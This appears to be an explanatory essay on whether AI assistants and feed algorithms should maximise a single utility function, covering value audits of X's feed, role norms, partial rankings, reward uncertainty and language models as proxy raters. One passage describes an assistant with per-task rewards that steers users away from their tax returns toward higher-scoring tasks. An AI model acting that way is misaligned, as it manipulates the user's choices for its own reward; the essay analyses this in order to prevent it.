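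A newer audit suggests that part of the problem is which behaviour an algorithm counts as a preference. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values 715 American users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with those expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30). But among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to express values the users cared less about (correlation −0.15).

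People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. In the code Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers have not tested it by changing the weights.

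Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much.

### Norms for an assistant

Better measures of what users want might be enough to fix a feed, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant needs a different kind of target, because a utility function is at best an approximate description of what a person prefers. People can't always rank their options, and the weights they use in one setting may not suit another. A standard reward function also scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. This makes it hard to express a wish to keep promises, since whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier.

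Giving the assistant a different reward function for each task can create an incentive for it to influence which tasks the user sets. Suppose it can earn 10 points for planning a holiday but only 5 for helping with a tax return. If it maximises its total over the day, it gains by steering the user away from their taxes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that ranks outcomes only within the same sequence of tasks, and so has no preference about which tasks the user sets. They admit that nobody yet knows how to train large systems to do this.

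They propose that an assistant should follow the norms of its role, which include not presuming to know what the user wants, refusing to help harm others, and leaving hard choices to the user. Their example of a hard choice is whether to stay in a democracy, at serious risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An assistant built to match preferences would recommend whichever option it estimated to score higher, while one that followed the norms of its role would explain the likely consequences and let the user decide.

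Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works partly this way. Developers usually ask annotators whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which is a question about a standard rather than about the annotator's own wishes. But asking about a standard doesn't get rid of unreliable data. The people who rated harm in the PluriHarms collection were judging by a standard, and they still often contradicted themselves. Norms can also conflict, for example when an honest answer would be unkind, and someone then has to decide which matters more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate this, but agreement may be hard to reach.

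For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They want researchers to learn from anthropology instead, and to study what particular groups of people care about and why.

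The percentages partly reflect how Smart and colleagues found the papers. They started from four well-known ones, mostly about learning from human feedback, and looked at papers that cited them. Their readers also agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper treated value as one thing or several, though they agreed 84% of the time about utility maximisation. Smart and colleagues think that anyone who uses these methods is committed to viewing people as utility maximisers. That seems too strong, since a developer can use the Bradley–Terry model just because it is easy to fit. They also found that most papers never define what they mean by values, which is harder to excuse.

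### Separate scores, partial rankings and uncertainty

Designers can avoid a single utility function in several ways, such as keeping different scores separate instead of adding them up. For example, an assistant helping someone find a flat could give each flat one score from 0 to 10 for rent and another for location, with higher scores for lower rents and better locations.

| Flat | Rent | Location |
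|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

B is better than C on both rent and location, so the assistant can rule out C without knowing how much the user cares about each. Choosing between A and B requires another rule. If the user puts rent first and uses location only to break ties, A wins. If they insist on a location score of at least 5, B wins. If they weight rent and location equally, the two flats tie.

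Separate scores are also easier to check. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports field experiments with job recommendations based on two scores, one for how well a job suits the person's preferences and one for their chance of being hired. Suppose someone would rate three jobs at 9, 6 and 2 out of 10, and has a 5%, 40% and 60% chance of getting them. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.45, 2.4 and 1.2, so the middle job comes out best, though it ranks first on neither score alone. If a rejection has a utility of zero, these products are expected utilities. A designer can test each score against its own data and still combine them into a single utility function.

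A partial order allows "no ranking" as a final answer. In the flat example, it would place B above C but leave A unranked against both, because A has the lowest rent and the worst location. The assistant could then drop C and show the user A and B.

To avoid being exploited, a system with unranked options can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this remedy, which comes from recent work on decision theory. Suppose the system swaps flat A for flat B, since neither is better. Without the rule, it could then swap B for flat A at a higher rent, because it doesn't rank those two either, and end up with its original flat on worse terms. With the rule, it would refuse the second swap because it has already given up A at the old rent.

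Designers can also give a system several possible reward functions and a probability for each. For example, an assistant booking a flight may be unsure what the user cares about most.

| What the user wants | Probability | Cheap flight with a tight connection | Direct flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to save money | 70% | 10 | 6 |
| Above all to arrive on time | 30% | −20 | 6 |

If the assistant acted only on the more likely reward function, it would book the cheap flight, which has an average value of 1, compared with 6 for the direct flight. Asking the user first would be better than booking either flight right away, because the assistant could then book the right one in either case, for an average of 8.8. The question is therefore worth asking unless the inconvenience to the user is greater than 2.8.

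This approach gives a system a reason to ask, but it has two weaknesses. The averages make sense only if the 10 and the −20 are on the same scale, and a person's choices don't determine whether they are. And asking helps only if one of the listed reward functions is roughly right.

### The case for a single utility function

Any of these systems still has to choose. A feed has to put some post first, and an assistant that can't reach the user has to book one flight or none. When a system with separate scores picks flat B over flat A, it in effect treats the better location as worth the higher rent. A utility function with written weights makes such trade-offs explicit. If an assistant values the user's time at 60 euros an hour, it will pay 100 euros more for a flight that is two hours shorter, and a user who disagrees with that value can change it.

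This advantage applies only to functions that people can read. The reward model used to train a chatbot also produces a single number, but nobody wrote down how it weighs accuracy against friendliness. Scoring the two separately would make that trade-off easier to see.

A utility function is also compact, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. A list of preferences between twenty flats would need 190 entries, one for each pair, and would not help rank a twenty-first. A utility function with two weights, one for rent and one for location, ranks all twenty-one.

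Finally, a complete ranking is easier to test than a partial order, because it predicts a choice from every pair of options. When a partial order leaves two options unranked, it fits either choice. A designer could avoid wrong predictions by leaving more pairs unranked, so they should decide which pairs to leave unranked before seeing the choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function is good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework. In these tasks, people usually know how they want to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort. They tend to see the result quickly and can easily correct a mistake. None of this is true of choosing a career, or of a feed that someone reads for years while their tastes change, partly because of what the feed shows them.

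How hard a system optimises also matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls two railway switches.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value in the system's function |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

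The system's utility function is right about three of the four outcomes, but maximising it will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, maximising a function that is wrong about a single outcome can lead to the worst result. The proof shows that such functions exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

As a precaution, designers can make a system optimise less. Suppose a system has 1,000 options, and its utility function gives the highest score to one that would be a disaster. If the system always picks the top option, it will choose the disaster. If it picks at random from the top 100, it will choose the disaster 1% of the time, though it will also usually miss the best option. A rough utility function is therefore safest for choosing among options that people have already found acceptable, such as trains in a timetable.

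### Language models as stand-ins for people

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and Smart and colleagues found that some researchers now use ratings from language models instead. Early results seemed encouraging because GPT-3.5's budget choices had been more consistent than people's.

But Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, found that this consistency depended on how they presented the choices. It dropped significantly when they gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, even though the budgets were the same. It also dropped when the model had to pick from 11 options instead of naming its own amounts. The preferences they estimated for the model varied much less than people's.

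More recent results are mixed, according to Andrews. In 2026, Tak and colleagues found that language models often violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but did so less when they reasoned for longer. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility, though some had unappealing goals. Another 2025 study, by Wen, found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices within a budget substantially less consistent. This is a particular problem for a stand-in, because it has to act as someone else.

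A language model can make perfectly consistent choices without matching anyone's preferences. Suppose Mia always spends 80% of her food budget on meat and the rest on vegetables, while Noah always spends 20% on meat. A model that always spends 50% on each matches their average and has a CCEI of 1, as they do, but it is wrong about both of them. The CCEI can't detect this error because it measures only how consistent the model's choices are with one another. Most real people also contradict themselves now and then, so a model that never does differs from them in that way too.

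A better test, which also applies to utility functions, is whether the model predicts particular people's new choices better than a guess based on what most people do. Consistency may help a model pass this test. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial choices that satisfied GARP, and it became substantially better at predicting consumers' choices. Andrews suggests penalising inconsistent choices when training language models, but only alongside other checks on what the models' choices are aimed at.
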